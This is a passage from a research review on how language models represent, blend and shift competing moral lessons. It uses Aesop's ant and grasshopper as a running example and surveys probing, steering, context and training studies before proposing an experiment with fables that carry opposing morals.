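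Post-training changed this structure differently in each family. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Yu and colleagues made the comparison at the layer where the base model's separation was clearest, so some of the weakening in Qwen could mean the information moved to another layer.

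The researchers also steered the models while asking them to fill in a moral questionnaire. In nearly every case, adding the direction for a moral foundation raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. Post-training made steering about three times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B and twenty times as strong in Mistral-7B, but made all four Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. So a model can still represent a value after post-training, but how easily steering can strengthen that value depends on the developer's post-training method.

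Answering questions about one value at a time is very different from choosing between thrift and generosity. A steering direction may also be less specific than its label suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares directions built for duty-based ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with directions built for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. According to the paper's title, the two are interchangeable.

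### The same components for morals, manners and prudence

If models represent moral values as directions, they might also have separate components for moral judgment. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for such components in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models. They focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

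They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, where one version is better than the other by some standard. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The table shows one pair for each standard, with a comparable question about the ant fable.

| Standard | Better / worse version | Comparable question in the fable |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child | Should the ant feed the grasshopper? |
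| Prudential | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip | Is it wise to store grain in summer? |
| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | Was the song any good? |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party | Was it rude to tell the grasshopper to dance? |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic | Did the grasshopper have reason to expect a mild winter? |

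Liga and colleagues gave the models each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is", and compared the probabilities of completions such as "right" and "wrong". To find the heads responsible, they ran each model on the worse version of a phrase but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version. They considered a head more important the further this moved the answer. They picked ten heads in each model using a separate set of moral pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs.

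The ten heads seem to be involved in evaluation in general. With the word "morally" in the prompt, they carried the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence (a ratio of 1.00), even though heads chosen in this way should favour moral pairs if any do. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. With it, removing the heads cut the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. The heads also responded when something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

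The models could still distinguish the standards. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase containing "is a matter of", the models matched the human raters' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time. But this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%.

These results are a problem for studies that call a component moral because it responds more to moral prompts than to neutral ones. Liga and colleagues first found many such features, but most of the response turned out to be to the word "morally". The features were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral question. Reblitz-Richardson's shared component needs the same scrutiny because the non-moral probes covered properties such as tense and topic but not prudence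 or manners. What the six moral directions have in common could therefore be part of how the model evaluates anything. Yu and colleagues did use social conventions as a comparison, which makes their evidence for distinct moral content somewhat stronger. Overall, the evidence makes a separate moral mechanism less likely but doesn't rule out distinct moral representations, and Liga and colleagues consider their findings compatible with both earlier studies.

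For the ant fable, this suggests that models use many of the same heads to judge thrift, which is mostly a prudential matter, and feeding the grasshopper, which is a moral one. Strengthening those heads to make a model more generous would probably also strengthen its approval of thrift. But none of the pairs set one standard against another, so the study can't show how the heads behave when prudence and care conflict. The evidence is also weaker for choices than for verdicts. When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets of heads.

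### Predicting which lesson a model will follow

A probe for care would probably detect care in a question about a hungry neighbour whether the model then recommended giving or refusing, because the question is about care either way. For the same reason, if fine-tuning removed one side of a value from a model's answers, a probe might still detect that side in the model's activations.

A readout trained on outcomes, like Che and Wu's, could do better. A researcher could write a few hundred requests about neighbours, savings and food, collect several replies to each, and label each reply as favouring thrift or generosity. The researcher would train the readout on some of the requests and use it to predict which value the replies to the rest would favour. If it beat a classifier given only the text, the researcher could add cues to the prompt, such as a nursery-rhyme style or a mention of a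 food bank, and check whether the prediction changed before the model replied. It should change if the model blends the two lessons in a way that depends on context. None of the studies above tried this on a model trained on stories with opposing morals.

Such a readout may not carry over to new kinds of text. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were trained on plain statements, and on the short narrative dilemmas they still ranked the moral text above its neutral match more than 90% of the time. But the cut-offs no longer worked, and the loyalty and authority probes classified the stories little better than chance. When Che and Wu tried to predict conflicts between pairs of values they hadn't used to train their readouts, they sometimes got the direction backwards. A probe trained on household budgets could likewise misclassify fables or get the direction of a conflict backwards.

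Predictions are also harder when a model reasons at length. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open models work through moral problems in four steps, and labelled each step by the ethical theory it relied on most. The main theory changed between steps more than half the time, and only about one answer in six kept the same one throughout. One step asked for multiple perspectives, which probably encouraged some of the changes. Still, a model that leans toward the ant at the end of the prompt might recommend feeding the grasshopper after reasoning through four steps.

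## The same model in different settings: how context changes its moral priorities

If a model keeps both lessons of the ant fable, as the mixture formula allows, its advice could change with the setting even when the moral question stays the same. Researchers have tested this by changing the context of a fixed question, such as the kind of text the model is writing, the role it plays, the stakes, the language, or a story placed before the question. Nearly all of them tested finished assistants, so their results concern how models use the values they already have, whether or not they came from stories.

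### One choice, five settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models more than 1.2 million choices between two options. In one experiment the options were outcomes, such as preventing a death in Europe, receiving $10,000 or saving 100 dogs. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes ten times in each order. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model preferred that outcome. They did this separately for five settings. In four, the model chose while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a vlog script. In the fifth, called "neutral", the prompt contained only the question.

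The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings. The rank correlation averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom throughout. Closer comparisons were less stable, and on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three settings.

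Trhlik and colleagues also compared the ratios between utilities, which show how much one outcome is worth relative to another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The value of a human life relative to a fixed sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89. Some pairs varied by a factor of more than 30, but a ratio can change greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero, so the medians are more trustworthy. When one model, Qwen3-30B, had to answer without reasoning first, its median ratio varied by a factor of only 1.36, so reasoning seems to amplify the setting's effect.

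A second experiment tested whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect. The models compared countries on questions ranging from which has "better vibes" to which has a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing how randomly the model picks its words in 8 of 150, about the 5% expected by chance.

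The neutral setting is also a context, and it may not show a model's real opinion any more than the other four settings do. On the subjective country questions, all five models leaned further toward the Global North in the neutral setting than they did on average, and further toward the Global South in vlogs. In the outcome experiment, the neutral setting differed from the rest more than any setting except Reddit. The models also wrote in a formal, essay-like style in the neutral setting and hedged most there. A bare question still resembles some kinds of training text, perhaps exams and surveys, more than others. So a researcher who asks a model outright whether the ant should share its grain learns how it answers bare questions, and its advice in the middle of a chat about a neighbour may differ.

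The model's choices may change between settings without any change in its own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what it predicts a Reddit user would choose, and the vlog script requires it to speak as the user. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. Either way, one lesson seems to override the rest when the stakes are extreme, and the model seems to blend lessons depending on context when the options are closer.

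### What a Kendall's W of 0.66 means

In an exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write about 100 topics in each of the five settings. Automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. For each emotion and trait, the researchers ranked the nine models within each setting, for instance from most to least fearful. They then used a statistic called Kendall's W to measure how well the five rankings agreed.

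To calculate W, add up each model's five ranks. If every setting ranks the models identically, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45, which is as spread out as they can be. If the rankings have nothing in common, the totals bunch around 25. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. For m rankings of n models, leaving aside a correction for ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

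With five settings and nine models, W is S / 1,500. If the rankings agree perfectly, S is 1,500 and W is 1. Five unrelated rankings would give an average W of 0.2.

W averaged 0.66 across the 11 traits, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. A W of 0.66 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between two settings, so a ranking based on news articles would only roughly match one based on vlogs.

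This result is weaker evidence about moral priorities than it may seem. W compares models with one another, so it would still be 1 if every model became equally more fearful in vlogs. The models were also nearly tied, with scores that typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points, so small changes can easily reorder them. Trhlik and colleagues take the result as a sign that such rankings are noisy, and they base their main argument on the choices between options.

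### Asking a model to take a side

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that, unlike a school essay, tell the model which value to favour. They wrote 36 dilemmas, each setting two of Schwartz's ten values against each other. In one, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses, so achievement conflicts with benevolence.

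Ten models answered several versions of each dilemma with no assigned role, then as a character who favours one value, and then as one who favours the other. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how closely its author resembled someone guided by a given value, and the researchers subtracted each model's average score. They expected the score for a value to be highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role favoured its rival, and in between with no role. This order held in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. The other seven were four ties and three reversals of 0.17 points or less.

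Any model good at playing a role would produce this order, so the 93 mostly confirms that these models play roles well. The position of the answers given without a role is more informative. The table averages the ten models' scores for the four values closest to the disputes in the ant fable.

| Value | Role favours it | No role | Role favours its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2.29 | 2.07 | −0.59 |
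| Security | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Self-direction | 1.85 | 1.30 | −0.33 |
| Hedonism | 0.72 | −1.41 | −1.79 |

When given no role to play, the models answered almost like advocates of benevolence and opponents of hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure. Yet they could argue for pleasure when a role called for it. A model that by default never defends the grasshopper for singing all summer may still be able to do so in a different role.

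The study is less helpful for conflicts between thrift and generosity. Schwartz's theory doesn't treat security and benevolence as opposites, so none of the dilemmas sets one against the other. The study comes closer to covering conflicts between duty and art, because several dilemmas set self-direction, which includes creating and choosing for oneself, against conformity or tradition.

Zhang and colleagues also found some limits to this flexibility. In one test, the prompt forbade compromise and warned that delay would bring disaster. All ten models then gave security a higher priority and hedonism a lower one. An urgent tone might therefore push a model toward the ant's side, at least when the alternative is pleasure. In another test, the models assessed claims that a given value does harm. They generally turned against six of the values, including power and hedonism, but no model turned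 against self-direction or universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

The researchers repeated these tests on Qwen2.5-32B before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The base model's answers already followed the expected order across the ten values, so the ability to switch sides did not depend on that training. But the training did change how the model reacted to pressure. Hedonism rose by 0.30 in the base model and fell by 0.96 in the tuned one, while universalism fell by 1.87 in the base model and barely moved in the tuned one. This fits the persona selection model, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and Zhang and colleagues call it exploratory.

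### When a change of answer is justified

A model is sometimes right to change its answer with the context. Doctors should normally tell patients the truth, but medical guidance lets them withhold information in the rare cases where hearing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes honesty to the court first and to the client second. A model that applied the same rule of honesty to both professions would sometimes give the wrong answer.

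*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses a standard called calibrated contextual adaptation, under which a model should change its behaviour when, and only when, the context changes the rule that applies. To decide which changes are justified, the two researchers used 24 professional codes and similar documents from medicine, law, finance and national security to identify what each field requires on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality.

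One set of scenarios tests when a lawyer may act without instructions. The lawyer should make a routine filing due today if the client is unconscious in hospital, but should keep trying to reach a client who has only missed two calls when there is no deadline. The difference is justified because the exception to needing instructions applies only in the first case.

Twelve models responded to 107 scenarios of this kind, and 95.9% of the time they recommended the action that the documents support, as judged by a panel of three language models. Only 46% of the responses cited the relevant professional rule, and most of the rest appealed to a general value or ordinary moral intuition. Many of the right answers may therefore have come from common sense rather than knowledge of how the rule differs between professions.

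Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi then changed details that should not affect the answer. Naming the profession changed the result by one percentage point, and so did asking the model to advise rather than decide. The stakes mattered much more. The models followed the professional rule 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, although the researchers wrote both versions so that the same duty applied.

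The largest effects were in medicine. Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule on honesty with patients in every high-stakes case but in only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. On medical confidentiality the pattern reversed, and ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B kept the patient's secret in 92.5% of low-stakes cases and 30% of high-stakes ones. In both areas the models disclosed more when the stakes were high, which followed the honesty rule but broke the confidentiality rule. These opposite effects partly cancel out in the overall gap of ten points.

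"Tell people when it matters" is a reasonable principle, even though it isn't the doctors' rule. The models' behaviour is unjustified by the standard of these codes, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi don't present the codes as moral truth. Most of the codes come from British, American or international bodies, and no practising professional checked the scenarios. The gap between high and low stakes was similar whichever judge scored the answers. But a 78-point gap on secrecy in national security disappeared when GPT-5.6 Luna was the only judge, so the researchers treat that result as an illustration.

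To use this method on the ant fable, a researcher would have to choose a rule in advance, since no profession supplies one. The researcher could use L'Estrange's rule, under which a user with food to spare ought to share it whether the neighbour faces a hungry night or starvation, so the advice should be the same in both cases. A researcher who started from a stricter rule of thrift, with an exception only for saving a life, would expect the advice to change.

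Most of the changes that Trhlik and colleagues found would be difficult to justify under any such rule. It is hard to think of a principle that makes a life worth more in a school essay than in a vlog. But if the model is writing in someone else's voice, a different answer may be an accurate portrayal of that person's views.

### Changing the language

A model could reasonably answer differently in different languages if their speakers live by different norms and the model adapts to them. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. One of its datasets, UniMoral, includes judgments of the dilemmas by speakers of each language. A model that adapted to each community should match its judgments about equally well, but on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian,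 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The moral arguments differed less than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B gave for its answers. Qwen's reasoning relied most on utilitarianism in five languages and relied more on duty only in Hindi. So the models did not seem to be switching between local moral traditions, and may partly have been misunderstanding the dilemmas. A model with weak Hindi could misread a dilemma and give a different verdict without any change in its priorities. Agreement scores alone can't distinguish a misreading from a change in priorities.

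The researchers also used OLMoTrace, which finds word sequences in a model's output that appear verbatim in its training data, to look for the origin of the answers. It works only when the training data is searchable, as it is for OLMo-2-32B, the model they used. They traced more than 26,000 responses in English and about 7,000 in the other languages.

Only about 3% of the words in the English responses overlapped with the training text that the tool retrieved, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped about equally. More than 90% of the documents retrieved for English came from one large web crawl. For Russian, the same crawl supplied only 18%, and more of the matches came from midtraining and post-training. The sources were mostly in the same language as the response. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model draws similar moral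 abstractions from different texts rather than copying its judgments.

That may be right, but matching words is a weak test of it. The researchers warn that a match does not show that a document caused the judgment. The lack of a match doesn't rule out influence either. A model might learn thrift from many ant fables and then tell a user to "set aside a little each month." OLMoTrace would match that phrase to pages about personal finance and miss the fables. To show that the fables influenced the advice, a researcher would have to train one model with them and another without.

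### Stories in the prompt

Reading a story first can also change how a model answers moral questions. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed grim narratives before the questions in Moral Scenarios, a standard multiple-choice test of moral judgment. They used 100 violent first-person accounts adapted from real murder cases and 200 everyday stories of deceit, neglect, violence and invaded privacy. Most of the ten models became less accurate. After the murder accounts, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B's from 53% to 39%, while that of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model hardly changed.

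These stories affected the models differently. GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became stricter and condemned harmless behaviour. Others became more tolerant in some cases and stricter in others. A few scores rose slightly. Errors increased most on ambiguous cases and on questions about vulnerable people.

Yu and colleagues compared the grim stories with no story at all, so some of the drop could come from having a long, irrelevant text in the prompt. A cheerful or dull story of the same length would have been a better control. Two of their other comparisons suggest that the content also matters. Stories about mistreating vulnerable people caused a larger drop on questions about vulnerable people than the murder accounts did, and first-person stories caused a larger drop than third-person versions of the same events.

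In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied models' internal representations instead. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then added up, over many questions, how much higher the probe scored the true answer than the false one. A positive total means that, overall, the model still represents the true answers as true, and a negative total means that it now represents the false answers as true.

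The total turned negative after conversations in which the model appeared to play a role. In one, a model praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this conversation, Gemma's representations of questions about chakras had flipped, while those of basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The researchers had replayed a script that Gemma did not write, so the flip didn't require Gemma to make the claims itself. In a staged argument between two models over whether they were conscious, the representation flipped each time the speaker changed.

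Stories changed the relevant representations much less than the role-play did. A science-fiction tale about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them, and a story in which a language model with the tested model's name becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues, who tested only these two stories, suggest that the model adapts more when the conversation implies that it has played a part than when the text is openly fiction.

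One study found that stories disturb moral judgment, and the other found that they hardly disturb the representation of fact. These findings are compatible because a model can continue to represent the sun as uninhabited while becoming more lenient about lying, just as a reader can be moved by a novel without believing it. The stories also differed in that the murder accounts were in the first person and drew on real cases, while the science fiction was written at the user's request. The stronger effect of first-person narratives is roughly what one would expect from the role-play results.

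Neither study measured how a model represents right and wrong after reading a story. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on ethical questions, and its output flipped when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give reversed answers. But they suspected that the probe was tracking which answer the prompt required. They corrected for this in later tests, which covered factual questions but not ethical ones.

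An experiment could combine the two by presenting one plot as labelled fiction, as a first-person confession and as a conversation in which the model plays the character, with a bland story of equal length as a control. The researcher would then ask moral and factual questions and record the model's answers and activations. If the bland story lowered moral accuracy as much as the grim one, distraction would explain most of Yu and colleagues' main result. The experiment could also use the ant fable, followed by the question about the hungry neighbour. This would test whether a story that recommends a norm makes the model more likely to follow it, which murder accounts and science fiction do not test.

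## Small models trained on contradictory texts

Researchers rarely know how often a large model's training text recommends thrift and how often it recommends generosity. If they instead train small models from scratch on text they generate, they can set how often each side of a contradiction appears. The most thorough experiment of this kind uses mathematics rather than stories.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

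Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* examines which solution a model favours when its training text contains both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem. The main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with worked steps. The latest version of the paper withdraws several claims from the first, mainly because the earlier measure of preference was misleading.

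In one version of the training text, the errors are random. For example, the correct simplification of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11, and an unrelated slip might lead to a wrong answer on the next problem. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5 here.

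The latest version measures preference as a share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for that problem. There are 12 on average when the errors are random and only one when they follow a false rule. The training data contains the correct solution once, one of the errors once and none of the others. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution the same probability as all the errors combined, a share of 50%. A higher share means the model favours the correct solution.

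The table shows the results in percent. The last column shows results on the older pairwise test, which measures how often a model rates the correct solution above a single wrong one.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 71.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 84.1 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 89.2 |
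| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 87.4 |

The largest model modestly favoured correct solutions over ones with random errors, and did so at almost the same rate, 59.4%, on a second set of problems. It did not favour correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. These false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, but when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the model still favoured the correct one just 49.3% of the time.

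The low shares in the smaller models are partly due to a flaw in the measure, so they are not clear evidence of a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest still gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions, while the largest gave them 0.3%.

### Why the pairwise test overstates the preference

Suppose a problem has four possible errors. A model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear, so it gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The model gets a perfect score on the pairwise test because the correct solution is more likely than any single error. But it has no overall preference for the correct solution, whose share of the total probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%.

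One of the withdrawn claims was that models prefer whatever compresses best. Krestnikov reasoned that one true rule takes less space to store than several false ones plus a record of where each applies. In the first version of the paper, he replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The share also did not rise in a second experiment, which varied the number of constants a false rule required the model to store from 1 to 64. Compression is now only the idea that motivated the work, although it remains in the paper's title.

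Splitting probability among many errors can also affect what a model writes. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but 35.5% after training with a false rule. Some of that gap may arise because these models always wrote the most probable next token, and the correct solution can be the most probable one when many errors divide the remaining probability.

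Something similar could happen with morals. For example, 40% of the versions of the ant fable might tell readers to save for winter, while twelve other morals appear in 5% each. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would still name saving every time if it always gave its most probable moral. The other morals would never appear in its answers, even though together they make up the majority, because each is less common than saving. Along with training on human preferences, this may help explain why Wu and Piper found so few unusual values in the morals that models wrote.

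### How far the analogy with morals goes

Two moral traditions are more like two consistent rules than like truth and random error. A storyteller who believes in thrift teaches it in tale after tale, and one who believes in generosity is just as consistent. If the mathematical result carried over, learning to predict equal numbers of both kinds of tale would not by itself make a model favor either moral.

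With unequal numbers, the more common lesson would probably win. The smallest model rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These pairwise results are more trustworthy because each problem has only one possible error. They count how often the model rated the false solution higher, so they can exceed 60% or 80% even if the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

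The result for consistent errors also held on ordinary prose. Krestnikov swapped the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo." Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs rated the true version higher only 46 to 49% of the time.

But correct answers in mathematics support one another. In one variant, Krestnikov built checks from other areas of mathematics into the problems, and the models then rated the correct solution above the consistent false one in 60 to 71% of pairs. He did not repeat this test with the share measure. Stories also contain checks of a sort, since a grasshopper that starves is evidence for thrift and an ant whose grain rots is evidence for sharing. However, a storyteller can write either outcome, so these checks don't favour one side as arithmetic does.

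Models sometimes favored the correct solution even when the false rule was consistent. One such rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution still had a 55.6% share against it in the largest model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation. A model might therefore favor one of two moral traditions that are equally common and equally consistent, for reasons that are not apparent from the tales.

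The models also learned only from these small training sets. Krestnikov repeated the main comparison in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters and found the same pattern, with shares of 56.6% against random errors and 49.3% against a false rule. But those models, too, were trained only on mathematics. A chatbot learns the ant fable along with a vast amount of other text about hunger, money and kindness, any of which could affect which lesson prevails.

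### Errors that follow a cue

In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the possible errors the same, about 17 for each problem, and varied how the training text picked one. In one version, the pick was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten amounts was added to the correct result, so a model could learn to predict the error from a ten-row table.

With random picks, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 54.9% on new problems. With the learnable one-digit cue, the share fell to 43.4%. It was about 49% when the cue was the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, and 54.8% when the cue was too complicated for the model to learn. The difference between random picks and the one-digit cue persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

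Predictable errors therefore retained more of the probability than unpredictable ones. The correct solution still had a 65% share when compared only with the error that the one-digit cue pointed to, so the model did not necessarily come to favor predictable errors over correct solutions. It may have become less confident in its arithmetic, and the versions of the training text did not contain exactly the same problems.

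In stories, a setting such as a feast could be a cue for a generous ending. But Krestnikov's cue only determined which error would appear, not whether the solution would be right. A closer parallel would use a cue that predicted which of the two rules the solution would follow.

### Lessons learned in separate genres

Opposing lessons may also come from different kinds of writing. A model might learn thrift mostly from financial advice and generosity mostly from religious tales. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tested whether models combine what they learn from different forms of the same material or learn each form separately.

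Howe and Wingate began with an extreme case. A model receives each token as a number, and they gave every token up to eight numbers, one for each "compartment." They divided ordinary web text evenly among the compartments. With two compartments, this is like reading half a library in English and the other half in a cipher that replaces every word. Unless the model worked out the cipher, it would have to learn English twice instead of learning it once from both halves.

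The models mostly learned the same material twice. A model with 41.9 million parameters and eight compartments needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy as the same model with one compartment. Final accuracy was also lower, and it fell further as compartments were added, in models from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. Howe and Wingate trained the models on at least six times as much text as a standard guideline recommends, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause.

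The penalty disappeared when all the copies of a word started training with identical internal values, so a shared solution did exist. Ordinary training starts the copies at unrelated values and did not reach it.

Howe and Wingate then added paired "translation" data, in which the same passage appears first in one compartment and then in another. The models soon learned to predict the second version almost perfectly, but in most cases this did not help them with ordinary text. The pairs did help when there were eight compartments, though the billion-parameter model improved only once pairs made up half of its training data. With two compartments, the pairs made that model slightly worse. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, let a smaller model benefit from the pairs with six compartments. The researchers can't explain why pairs work better when there are more compartments.

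L'Estrange's edition of Aesop is a kind of paired text, with tales followed by commentaries that draw general lessons from them. By analogy, a model could learn to predict the commentaries very well without applying their lessons to a question about a neighbour.

Real genres share most of their vocabulary, but a second experiment suggests that this isn't always enough for a model to connect them. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as short biographies and as questions with answers. They chose that number so that the facts would strain the memory of a model with 35 million parameters. The table shows how many facts the model could recall when continuing a biography.

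| Training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

Models trained on the question-and-answer format recalled nearly all the facts when asked in that format. The two formats seem to have competed for limited capacity, and the simpler one displaced the other, especially when they shared a vocabulary. A lesson might similarly be easier to learn from a blunt proverb than from a long tale, and the proverb could displace the tale. That is less likely in a large model, which has ample capacity for a few moral lessons.

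If a model did keep genres apart, its lessons about thrift and generosity might never conflict, and its advice would depend on which genre a question resembled. It would also have little chance to learn a principle like L'Estrange's, which requires weighing the two lessons against each other.

Large models probably keep genres only partly separate. Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes in almost the same broad order whether they were writing an essay or a vlog script, and *Story Imprinting* reports traits passing from stories into ordinary conversations. But Howe and Wingate cite evidence that leading models can recite many facts in an encyclopedia-style passage but can't recall them when asked directly. Their own results come from small models and, apart from the biography experiment, mostly from single training runs.

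### An experiment with opposing fables

No published study appears to have trained a model from scratch on fables with opposing morals in known proportions. Among the nearest studies, *Where Knowledge Collides* trains on biographies that contradict each other, but it starts from pretrained models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trains from scratch, but the text it varies is about AI.

Most of the materials for such a study already exist. *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2026) describes three million English fables, averaging 325 words, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt specified a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral, each chosen from 100 options. The fables cost $405.76 to generate, and the lists of options and the code are public. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) offers an alternative, with about two million stories per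 language and open code for generating stories and training models.

The existing fables can't supply the contradiction themselves because their morals mostly agree. In a sample of 5,000, 62% touched on kindness and 36% on sharing, and characters who stole or deceived always faced consequences in the ones the researchers inspected. A researcher would therefore need to write new options and generate the fables in pairs, changing only the ending and the moral:

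| Part of the prompt | Thrifty version | Generous version |
|---|---|---|
| Character and trait | A careful ant | A careful ant |
| Setting | A meadow in early winter | A meadow in early winter |
| Conflict | A hungry cricket asks for grain | A hungry cricket asks for grain |
| Resolution | The ant refuses, and its grain lasts exactly until spring | The ant shares, and the cricket later saves it from a flood |
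| Moral | Keep your savings for your own hard times | Share your food with anyone who is hungry |

The researcher would train separate models on mixtures in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the fables were generous. At the price Nadăș and colleagues paid, half a million new fables would cost about $68. To measure the result, the researcher would stop an unseen fable just before the ant replies and add up the probabilities of a fixed list of short replies that give food, then do the same for replies of equal length that refuse it. The measure would be

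share of giving = P(give) / (P(give) + P(refuse))

A model that matched frequencies would score 30% after training on 30% generous fables. Models trained only on thrifty or only on generous fables would show how close scores come to 0% and 100% without contradictory training texts. If the mixed models consistently scored above the frequency of generous fables, generosity would have an advantage that frequency didn't explain. Since neither moral is the correct answer, the researcher would need to repeat the test with other wordings and plots to learn whether the advantage came from the lesson or from how the fables expressed it.

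Three changes to the training fables would test the other possibilities:

- **Scattered opposition.** Replace the generous morals with many unrelated ones, to see whether thrift gains probability or only becomes the most common single answer.
- **A cue or a principle.** In one set, make the ant share only in tales set by a river. In another, make it share only when its store is full. New fables that vary the river and the store separately would show which of them the model had learned to follow.
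- **A second genre.** Add letters of advice that never mention lending tools, and teach lending only through fables. If the advice in new letters about tools changed with the proportion of fables that favoured lending, the lesson would have crossed from one genre to the other.

The training is feasible for a small research group. In *TF3-RO-50M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026) trained a model with 51.65 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens of these fables in Romanian translation. The new study should also include larger models, because the preference for correct solutions in Krestnikov's main experiment appeared only at 86 million parameters.

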